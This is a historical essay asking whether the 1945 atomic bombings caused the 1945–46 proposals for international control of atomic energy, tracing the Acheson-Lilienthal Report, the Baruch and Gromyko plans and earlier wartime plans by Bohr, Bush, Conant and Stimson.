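# Did Hiroshima produce the 1945–46 proposals for international control of atomic energy?

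## The bombings, the four measures of 1946 and the question about them

In the 1940s, "international control of atomic energy" meant placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants used to make them, under binding international rules or an international body. Governments took up the idea within months of the US atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but their talks had failed by the end of 1946. Politicians still cite the episode as a precedent. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, used it to argue for global rules on artificial intelligence in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the think tank Chatham House. *UK's Cooper*, a report by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, quotes her as saying that governments agreed on nuclear technology only once Hiroshima had shown them its "terrifying power", and that the world cannot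 afford to wait for an AI equivalent.

Taken literally, Cooper's sentence describes only the order of events. People usually understand it to mean that the display of power caused the agreement, which easily leads to the more general claim that catastrophe reliably produces governance. The years 1945 and 1946 are a good test of that claim because the proposals came quickly and are recorded in dated documents.

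### From the secret project to December 1946

The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, in secret from 1942. Its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, the rare form of uranium that can explode. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other bomb material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The project exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three weeks later American aircraft bombed Hiroshima, and three days after that they bombed Nagasaki. Estimates of the dead in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The low figure comes from American surveys of the 1940s and the high one from Japanese-led work of the 1970s.

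| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1945 | Secretary of War Henry Stimson forms the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar atomic policy |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada issue the Agreed Declaration, which calls for a United Nations commission |
| 27 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, propose the commission |
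| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet plan |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| 30 December 1946 | The UNAEC votes for the American principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |

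Four measures in this list need explaining: the commission, the two American plans and the American law. The Soviet plan was a reply to these four, and the Baruch Plan is hard to understand without it.

### The commission

The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, the first resolution the Assembly ever adopted, gave the UNAEC four tasks. It was to make specific proposals:

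- for exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- for controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that nations used it only for peaceful purposes;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept the rules against states that broke them.

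The work was to proceed in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The UN General Assembly's voting record (1946) shows that 47 of the 51 members voted in favor and four did not vote. The resolution was easy to support because it committed members only to further talks.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission consisted of the states on the Security Council plus Canada, twelve in all at the start, and made its decisions by majority, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946). On matters of security, however, it answered to the Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. A majority could therefore outvote the Soviet Union in the commission, but the Soviet Union could still veto the measure in the Council. The commission also set aside other weapons of mass destruction because it considered atomic energy more urgent.

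### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The United States needed a position for the new commission. On 7 January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary, to study controls and safeguards. The committee soon decided that nobody could judge safeguards without a plan, and gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants worked nearly full time for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed something much more radical than the inspection system they had begun with. The State Department published it as a basis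 for discussion, expressly not as policy.

Most people who thought about the problem in late 1945 imagined a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it. The consultants came to think this hopeless. Most of the steps needed to produce atomic power are also needed to make a bomb, and a reactor that makes heat can also make plutonium. An inspector at a lawful national plant would therefore have to find out what its owners intended to do with the product, which instruments could not detect. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, in a field that changed constantly, because they could not look for a factory without knowing how it worked.

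The board also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium 235 by passing gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as the accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Good scientists would not take such a job. Every inquiry would also cast doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens, and a nation that suspected its neighbor of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first. This last problem seems the most serious, since better instruments would not remove it.

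Barnard and colleagues avoided the difficulty by changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, a national mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and other governments need not wait for proof of a bomb. The argument depends on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which the consultants took some trouble to establish. Thorium, a similar metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either metal seemed rare, so only a limited number of places would need watching.

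The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do the mining and refining itself. It would own the stockpiles, and build and run all plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it. Nations and private firms would keep what the consultants considered safe: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors running on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

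The consultants did not think the Authority could defend those plants. Any United Nations guard would be a token force against the host country's army. They proposed spreading mines, stockpiles and plants among countries to keep what they called a strategic balance. If one nation seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and would start level. In early 1946, by contrast, everything was in the United States, and other nations could only trust American intentions or build in secret. The plan offered an odd kind of security, because it would have put bomb-making capacity into countries that had none and, if it broke down, would have provided warning and an even race. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

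The safe half of the scheme relied on denaturing, which means mixing the bomb material with another isotope of the same element, a form with the same chemistry but a different atomic weight. Ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the two. The board said the mixture could not readily be made into a bomb but would still work as reactor fuel. Anyone who diverted the fuel from one power reactor might then need two or three years to make a few weapons.

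Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make uranium harmless, and within two weeks the government corrected this impression. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, carried a statement by twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, who had also written the original report. They wrote that building a plant to undo the denaturing and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but only months if the plant already existed. Without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, it would be unwise to count on even one year. In some cases the added isotope would only weaken a bomb. They thought denaturing could still help but could not remove the danger by itself.

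Denaturing has proved less effective for plutonium than for uranium. Power stations today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, though anyone with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. The isotope added to plutonium makes a weapon harder to design but not impossible, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than it looked in March 1946, though they had said themselves that it would move.

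Barnard and colleagues were deliberately vague about timing. Control had to begin with raw materials and then extend to plants, but sharing knowledge of the bomb itself could wait until the last stage. Acheson's committee judged that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year effort to build its own bomb by as much as a year. The consultants left governments to decide when the United States should stop making bombs. They wrote that the order of these steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it could work.

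### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American position. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), changed other parts of the earlier proposal but kept the Authority, its control over dangerous plants, its monopoly on research on explosives and the spreading of plants among countries. Baruch also kept denaturing but warned that the public had overestimated it.

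Punishment moved to the center. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning and on the balance of plants. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for five offenses:

- illegally possessing or using a bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- willfully interfering with the Authority's work;
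- running dangerous projects without a license or against its terms.

Baruch also pointed to the Nuremberg trials of German leaders as a model for punishing individuals.

Baruch's demand about the veto followed from this. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could shield itself. Baruch asked that no veto protect a state that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes, and said the request applied only to this subject. The argument was that a nation that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Council.

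Baruch was firmer about stages than the consultants had been. He said the charter should set the stages or specify how the parties would move from one to the next. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once an adequate control system was operating effectively and the punishments were in place. After the first explanations, it would disclose nothing more until the treaty was ratified. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* summarizes the American position as requiring agreement before any American reductions.

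The change on mining attracted less notice. The consultants had wanted the Authority to own or lease the deposits and mine the ore itself. Baruch asked only that it bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with the form of control depending on the type of deposit, and that it otherwise interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. This would have been easier for mining companies to accept, but it also made violations harder to recognise. Under the earlier plan, any mining outside the Authority would have been a warning sign. If private mines may lawfully operate, someone has to inspect what they do with the ore.

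### The Soviet reply and the American law

Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a treaty text, which the United Nations published as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that the treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed. According to an Eisenhower Library chronology that ICAAD has put online, the weapons were to be destroyed within three months of ratification, and the Soviets insisted on keeping the Security Council veto over any system of control.

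The Gromyko Plan provided for little enforcement. *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand press report of July 1946 in the archive Papers Past, states that Gromyko wanted each nation to punish violators within its own borders. *Atomic Energy Control*, also in Papers Past, reports that he argued the next month that sanctions against a state were a matter for the Security Council and that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. This was close to the bare promise that Acheson's committee had dismissed in March. The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. Only the United States had bombs in 1946, so the Gromyko Plan's three-month deadline would have disarmed it before anyone could check other countries. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have admitted geologists and inspectors while the United States still had its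 bombs.

The fourth measure was the United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which put the American program under a civilian commission. It was the only domestic measure of the four and the only one that regulated any actual plant.

### Existence, disclosure and destruction

"Hiroshima" in Cooper's sentence covers three possible causes: existence (the bomb could be built), disclosure (the public learned of it) and destruction (it wrecked two cities and killed many of their people). Each could in principle have happened without the next. A secret test would have shown only that the bomb could be built, and an announced explosion over empty desert would have informed the public without destroying a city.

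A cover story about an exploding ammunition store kept the Trinity test secret. On 6 August 1945, Truman announced that an American aircraft had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, so most people learned at the same moment that such a weapon existed and that it had destroyed a city. Nobody who had not already known about the bomb had the chance to react to its existence without also knowing of its use.

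The official papers do little to show whether the proposals responded to the bomb's existence, its disclosure or its use. The General Assembly set up its commission to deal with problems raised by the "discovery of atomic energy", which fits existence. Barnard and colleagues traced the first demands to outlaw the weapon to the moment when "the news of the atomic bomb" reached the world. That phrase suggests disclosure, but the news was of a bombing. The Agreed Declaration of November 1945 reasoned that the weapon was more destructive than any known before, that no adequate defense existed and that no nation could keep a monopoly. A physicist could have written all three reasons before the Trinity test. But diplomatic wording like this cannot show what moved the people who signed it.

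The effect of the bomb's existence is easier to isolate, because some officials and scientists knew of the project while it was still secret, and what they proposed before August 1945 cannot have been a response to Hiroshima. The difference between the bomb's existence and its use matters for anyone who hopes for a warning shot, a limited disaster that moves people to prevent a greater one. If disclosure of the bomb led to the proposals, a convincing demonstration that killed nobody might have the same effect.

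The writings of historians and participants can support three views. The first is that the bombings produced the proposals by turning a secret into a public fear that governments had to address. The second is that people who knew the bomb was coming were already planning international control before August 1945, and the bombings determined little more than the timing of the proposals. The third is that the bombings made agreement harder, because they showed the Soviet Union what the United States could do with its monopoly and gave both governments reasons to distrust any plan the other put forward.

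## The view that the bombings produced the proposals

Some of the people who built the bomb made this argument before anyone had used it. In the summer of 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, asked colleagues to oppose the bomb's immediate use against Japan, but Edward Teller, another project physicist, refused to help. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, wrote that the only hope was to get the facts before the people, which might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. He thought that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing."

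The rest of the letter gives this view less support. Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and thought survival depended on abolishing war, so the plans of 1946 were not what he had in mind. His main concern was secrecy. He thought that scientists had no special right to decide how governments used the bomb, and that the public could not decide until it knew the facts. He saw combat use as one way to inform the public and thought it might be the best.

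James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior managers, put more weight on the destruction itself. Jennet Conant's biography *Man of the Hour* describes his main argument for combat use as the need to prove the bomb's "devastating strength" to the world. He argued that nations would then see that war had become too destructive, and diplomats could use the threat to get agreement on outlawing the weapon. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told Stimson in June 1945 that without a "military demonstration" it might be impossible to persuade countries to make sacrifices for lasting security. Compton, Oppenheimer and two other physicists wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) that the first use should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", though they also wanted to save American lives.

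It is hard to know how far these men believed their own argument. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017), Hershberg, a historian and biographer of James Conant, leaves open whether they were rationalizing something they knew would happen anyway. Truman was not going to hold back a finished weapon. But Conant and Compton were already convinced before Hiroshima that the bomb required control. They were predicting how its use would affect everyone else, and we can test that prediction against the record after August 1945.

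### Why a radical plan got a hearing

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about governing new technologies, artificial intelligence among them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, give four conditions that allowed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to gain support:

- The public and the elite increasingly saw atomic weapons as a threat. Many people expected any future major war to wipe out cities and kill millions.
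- A terrible war had just ended, and people felt that ordinary politics had failed.
- Postwar reconstruction and growing American influence made new international bodies possible, such as the United Nations and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy.
- The atomic scientists generally backed the report, and their new fame gave them access to the press and to government.

The war and the new institutions would have existed in 1945 without the atomic bomb, but they cannot fully explain the proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no other armament attracted proposals like these in the 1940s, so something about the bomb made the difference. Their account of the public mood combines fear for cities with amazement at how fast the project had worked and hopes of cheap electricity and new medicines. Only the fear has much to do with what happened to Hiroshima. They do give the destruction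 some weight, noting that the world had seen atomic weapons destroy cities and that future technologies may differ in this respect.

These conditions explain why people were willing to listen to the report. The American government had committed to international control some months earlier, and the papers from those months record its reasons.

### From Stimson's memorandum to Acheson's committee

Stimson made the first proposal, five weeks after Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July, he had asked Truman whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. By September he had decided that American possession of the bomb could not force the Soviet Union to change internally. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) proposed that, after talks with the British, the United States approach Moscow directly.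 It would offer to stop making and improving bombs and to impound those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same and all three agreed not to use the bomb without the consent of all.

Stimson's main reason was that Soviet distrust would grow, and a secret arms race would follow, if the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He also thought the bomb too revolutionary for the old methods of secrecy and military superiority, because the human power to destroy was growing faster than human self-control. He does not mention Hiroshima or Nagasaki in the memorandum. He refers to the bomb's use only once, as a source of prestige. The world had accepted that use as the product of American initiative and industry, he wrote, and he thought this would help win Soviet acceptance of an American proposal.

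The cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, and Truman asked those present for their views in writing. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson for two reasons. The experts had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years, so the American monopoly would end. The scientists had also advised that a war fought with the bombs an arms race would probably produce might end civilization. Patterson, too, did not mention Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and he worried most about bombs that had not yet been built.

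Truman's message to Congress of 3 October presented the bombings as an achievement, crediting the bomb with shortening the war and saving the lives of Allied soldiers. Truman made a separate case for international arrangements, which was close to Stimson's. He argued that atomic energy was too revolutionary a force to be treated in terms of old ideas, and that other countries could in time catch up. He promised talks with Britain and Canada first and with other nations later.

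To prepare for those talks, Byrnes turned to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Bush's plan of 5 November was the first to set out stages, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Nations would begin by sharing basic science, then accept inspection while gradually exchanging more practical knowledge, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes also wanted to know what to do with American bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves (1945) tentatively suggested that the country keep making the explosive material but store it as metal bars, which international inspectors could eventually examine. They wanted to show good will by removing the threat of a sudden American attack. General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, so the idea had support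 within the military.

The Agreed Declaration of 15 November gave the three reasons already described: unprecedented destructive power, no adequate defense and no lasting monopoly. Acheson's consultants enlarged on them the following March, in a report published by the Department of State. They wrote that Americans had been quick to recognize a weapon for destroying enemy cities and their populations. They saw no need to repeat the "probable horrors" of a war in which both sides used it, and they described a deep public horror at "these future possibilities". The official reasoning comes no closer to Hiroshima than this, and the passage concerns a future war in which American cities would burn too. One could fairly reply that readers could imagine such a war because they had read about the two Japanese cities, so nobody in Washington needed to name them. An omission from a policy paper is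 weak evidence, but this one carries some weight because Stimson, Patterson and the consultants all left out the two cities while explaining their other reasons in some detail.

Byrnes came to support international control for a different reason. He had hoped the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable", as Hershberg recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview, but Stalin made light of the weapon in public and ordered a crash program to build one. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Byrnes accepted a cooperative approach after realizing that the bomb was not helping in negotiations with the Soviets. In December he took Bush's plan to Moscow, modified so that work on one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they then surprised Byrnes by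 agreeing to a United Nations commission, provided that it answered to the Security Council on matters of security.

This episode is hard to reconcile with the view that governments acted out of awe at Hiroshima. Byrnes had tried to exploit that awe and turned to the United Nations when the attempt failed. The bombings were still among the causes, since without them Byrnes would have had less to bargain with and less reason to be disappointed. But if they had intimidated Moscow as he hoped, he would have had less reason to offer international control.

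Besides Acheson, the committee that Byrnes appointed on 7 January 1946 consisted of Bush, Groves, James Conant and John McCloy, who had been Stimson's assistant secretary, so men who had managed the bomb in wartime held four of the five seats. On 24 January the General Assembly created the UNAEC, again without citing the bombings. The committee's consultants had first met the day before. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the Department of State published, they wrote that their starting point was "a political commitment already made" by the United States, and that it was not their job to analyze in detail the arguments behind it. The report explains why they preferred international ownership to inspection, but it is much weaker evidence of why the country wanted control in the first place, because officials had already settled that question in the autumn.

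### What the public wanted

The bombings might still have worked through public opinion, with frightened voters pushing their leaders toward control. The polls do not fit this well. Gallup reported on 26 August 1945 that 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings, according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*, although half had opposed the use of poison gas. That autumn the pollster Elmo Roper offered people a choice of four opinions for *Fortune* magazine:

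| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States should have used the two bombs on cities, just as it did | 53.5% |
| It should quickly have used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| It should first have dropped one on an unpopulated region as a demonstration | 13.8% |
| It should not have used any | 4.5% |

In another 1945 Gallup poll, people had to choose whether the United States should keep the secret of the bomb to itself or put it under the United Nations Security Council, and over 70 percent chose to keep it. But someone could want to keep the secret and still favor international control, with inspectors in every country. Stimson's proposal did not involve revealing how to make the weapon, as Patterson took care to point out. Still, a public that had drawn the lesson Conant hoped for would probably have answered differently, and Truman's government supported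 international control more than the voters did.

Some Americans were appalled from the start. The *Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine, condemned the attack on "two helpless cities" and called on the churches to dissociate themselves from it. Such protests were unusual. *Why We Dropped the Bomb* (Bernstein, 2005) finds that Truman's defense of the decision met little mainstream criticism during his presidency. The protesters asked whether the United States had done wrong, whereas Stimson and Bush, who were planning international control, worried about what other countries would be able to do in ten years.

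### The scientists' movement

The scientists' campaign is better evidence for the view. Until 6 August 1945 they could raise their worries only with officials, in secret. By the end of the year they had formed several groups that campaigned for international control, and reporters and senators wanted to hear from them. They also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of what the weapons could do.

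The deaths in Japan affected many of the scientists personally. Hershberg told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the scientists had held parties after the Trinity test. They held none when they understood that each bomb had killed roughly a hundred thousand people, and one scientist became physically sick. Although they had known what they were building, the deaths still shocked them, and it is reasonable to think that this sent some of them into politics.

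Their best-known publication, *One World or None*, drew directly on the destruction. The one-dollar book appeared in early 1946 with 17 contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners. One contributor, the physicist Philip Morrison, had inspected Hiroshima after the surrender and described the same damage as if it had happened in New York. The Department of State's report records that he also belonged to the technical committee that advised Acheson's consultants on inspection, so someone who had seen the ruins helped to shape the American plan. Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, complained that some Americans had "almost forgotten" the bomb and that others thought of it as just another weapon. If that was right, the shock had begun to wear off before the UNAEC met, and it took a campaign to revive it.

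The movement had its clearest success in domestic policy. Scientists objected to the military-backed May-Johnson bill of October 1945, and many worked for Senator Brien McMahon's alternative. Their influence on foreign policy is harder to measure. They made the Acheson-Lilienthal Report respectable, but Stimson, Bush and Byrnes had set the policy before most of the groups were fully organized. Albert Einstein and Szilard did not found the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the cause, until May 1946.

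### Destruction or disclosure

The destruction of the two cities could have produced the proposals only if people knew about it in time, and what they knew in the first year was limited. The government supplied much of the early coverage. On the day of the first attack, *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* gave the public the story of the project "in broad dimension", and the next morning's papers printed the War Department's official history. Drollette (2026), in *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, describes an effort by the project to co-opt the press and play down the human toll. The Americans whom Gallup polled in August 1945 had read much about a scientific triumph but very little about burns or radiation sickness.

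Public criticism gathered strength only in 1946. On 1 May the *Bulletin* published the Franck Report, in which Chicago scientists had argued against a surprise attack, and the broadcaster Raymond Swing publicized it nationally. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*, an extract from the American Heritage essay, recounts that Einstein "deplored" the bombing on the front page of the *New York Times*. On 31 August the *New Yorker* devoted an entire issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors through the attack and its aftermath. For many Americans this was the first account of the bombing from the ground. Hersey's article appeared five months after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, eleven weeks after Baruch's speech and a month after Truman signed the McMahon Act, so it cannot have caused any of them.

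Hersey's article also did little for international control after it was published. According to Sherwin's *Hiroshima as Politics and History* (1995), it prompted James Conant to write to Stimson that autumn, warning that growing criticism of the bombings was undermining the credibility of the American nuclear monopoly and that only Stimson could answer it effectively. Stimson responded with *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), which defended the attacks as the alternative to invading Japan. Conant had wanted the world to see what the bomb did to a city, but when Americans finally saw it in detail, he treated their reaction as a problem for national policy.

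Defenders of the view can answer that nobody needed Hersey to grasp the scale of the damage. Truman's announcement of 6 August threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". Jennet Conant writes that, by early estimates, most of the city was in ruins and casualties were perhaps 200,000, ten times what Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee to expect. On 7 August the *New York Times* military analyst Hanson Baldwin wrote that the country had "sowed the whirlwind", and the *Washington Post* reported that most Americans were in a state of bewildered awe. All this came five weeks before Stimson's memorandum.

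This answer shows that readers in August 1945 knew one aircraft could destroy a city, which was enough to make them afraid for their own, but it does not establish that the fear required actual deaths. Like the official papers, the early editorials were about the future of civilization, and their writers had hardly any details from Japan. A filmed explosion over a desert, with a map of Chicago laid over the blast area, might have conveyed the same danger, although the Interim Committee's scientific advisers doubted that a harmless test would impress the Japanese.

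James Conant's reaction suggests that, at least for an expert, seeing the explosion was enough to cause alarm. He watched the Trinity test from about six miles away and for a moment thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The next day he wrote that it had looked like the end of the world, and that this impression was perhaps "only premature on a time scale of years." In September he asked Harvard's librarian what it would take to microfilm the essential record of civilization and bury copies around the country. By November he was telling senators that fear of retaliation would not stop a nation from attacking, and that international control was "the only line of defense" (*Conant Raps Atom Secrecy*, The Harvard Crimson, 1945). Jennet Conant dates this foreboding from Trinity, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

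## The view that control was already being planned

James Conant had been working on how to govern atomic energy for about a year before he watched the Trinity test, and others had raised the question earlier. Vannevar Bush and President Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" at some length on 9 October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, though neither followed it up. In *Present Status and Future Program* (December 1942), Bush asked for instructions on what the project would mean for international relations after the war. Nobody had yet used a bomb, so these men's proposals were a response only to the prospect that one would likely be built.

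### Bohr's proposal and its refusal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest full case for international control. He escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and joined the British-American project. Oppenheimer later recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. Bohr wrote to Churchill in May 1944 and prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July. He published long passages from the memorandum in 1950.

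In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) argued that without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. The project had turned out smaller than expected and production would get easier, so other countries would follow. To prevent a secret race, governments would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another. They would hardly do that unless each got a guarantee of common security. Bohr therefore wanted the countries in the lead to approach their allies early, while the war was still on and the bomb unfinished. In a supplement of March 1945, he warned that a later approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

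Teller and Conant expected the bomb's use to persuade people. Bohr thought the shared danger was persuasive enough, and he wanted talks to begin before the question of using the bomb arose.

Roosevelt had a long conversation with Bohr in August 1944. On 18 September he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and rejected the idea. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) wrote that the suggestion of informing the world with a view to an international agreement "is not accepted". (Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project.) They agreed to keep the matter secret and to continue full collaboration between their two countries after Japan's defeat. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

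Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House and asked whether the project's managers trusted Bohr. Bush's note of the meeting, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), shows that he thought Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and keep it under British and American control after the war. Bohr had written nearly the opposite. Bush and Conant produced their own plan eight days later, so they probably reached similar conclusions without Bohr's help.

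### Bush, Conant and Stimson

At the same meeting Roosevelt spoke of complete atomic exchange with Britain after the war, which alarmed Bush. Bush (1944) wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he had told Stimson an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret and lead to a clash perhaps 20 years later. Stimson agreed that they should explore an international agreement, but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain it. He thought they should try anyway, even if it only completed the record.

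Bush and Conant gave him their memorandum on 30 September. By the Department of Energy's account, they forecast that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries freely exchange scientific information under an international organization, whose staff would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities everywhere. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, adds that they warned of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs.

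Bush and Conant's forecast was a little early, since the first Soviet test came just under five years after it, in August 1949. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years. A year after the forecast, Patterson gave Truman a range that ran almost exactly from Bush and Conant's figure to Groves's. The argument that the monopoly would not last was prominent in the autumn of 1945, but it was already a year old.

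Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt. In October, Bush wrote to Conant about the long-term control of biological weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Biological Warfare: Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (2012) that Bush and Conant also meant this work to test reactions to the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Truman knew almost nothing about the project. On 25 April, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told him that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city with a single bomb. Stimson expected the American lead to be temporary. He thought a small nation or even a group might one day build such a weapon in secret and use it without warning against a much larger country. He wrote that control would require "thorough-going rights of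 inspection" and internal controls that no government had ever contemplated. Stimson reached this view more than three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the destruction he foresaw was roughly what happened.

The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May, could not agree on what to do. Bush and Conant wanted free exchange of information within an international organization. Groves counted on a long American advantage, and Byrnes wanted to press ahead with production and bargain from strength. The committee tentatively sided with Byrnes, concluding that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

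On 6 June Stimson described to Truman a plan in which all countries would make their atomic work public and an international committee would have complete power to inspect them. He admitted that the Soviets might refuse. He said the United States should under no conditions disclose its secrets before control was in place. Baruch's reluctance a year later to disclose more before ratification, which the Soviets so disliked, therefore had a precedent from before the bombings.

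Bush and Conant made the last wartime proposal on 19 July 1945, three days after Trinity, when they gave the Interim Committee a tentative memorandum on setting up international control within the United Nations. The committee put it off until after the Potsdam conference, when more members would be available, and Bush and Conant agreed. In June the committee had recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps suggest future talks. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and did not mention control.

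### What the 1946 plan inherited

The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, shares several features with these plans.

| Feature | Wartime plans | Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of science | Full and free exchange of scientific information | Gradual disclosure, with knowledge of the bomb itself last |
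| Inspection | The main safeguard, covering laboratories, factories and military sites | A support for international ownership |
| International body | An inspecting organization; Bohr added a standing committee of experts | An Atomic Development Authority that runs plants and does research |
| Stages | No worked-out sequence, though Stimson wanted control before disclosure | Control of raw materials first, then plants, with the timing left to governments |
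| Ownership of mines and plants | Supervision, with ownership left to others | The Authority owns or leases the mines and runs all dangerous plants |

The scientific exchange, the international body and the right to look inside other countries all date from 1944. Bush's plan of November 1945 added stages. Ownership was the new idea of 1946, although Bohr had partly anticipated it. He suggested that the international organization decide the conditions under which countries could use atomic energy in industry, with safeguards to keep anyone from assembling an explosive. This resembles the consultants' division between safe and dangerous activities.

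During the war, the United States and Britain had already bought up uranium ore abroad through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust, to keep others from getting it. The consultants proposed putting a similar monopoly under international ownership.

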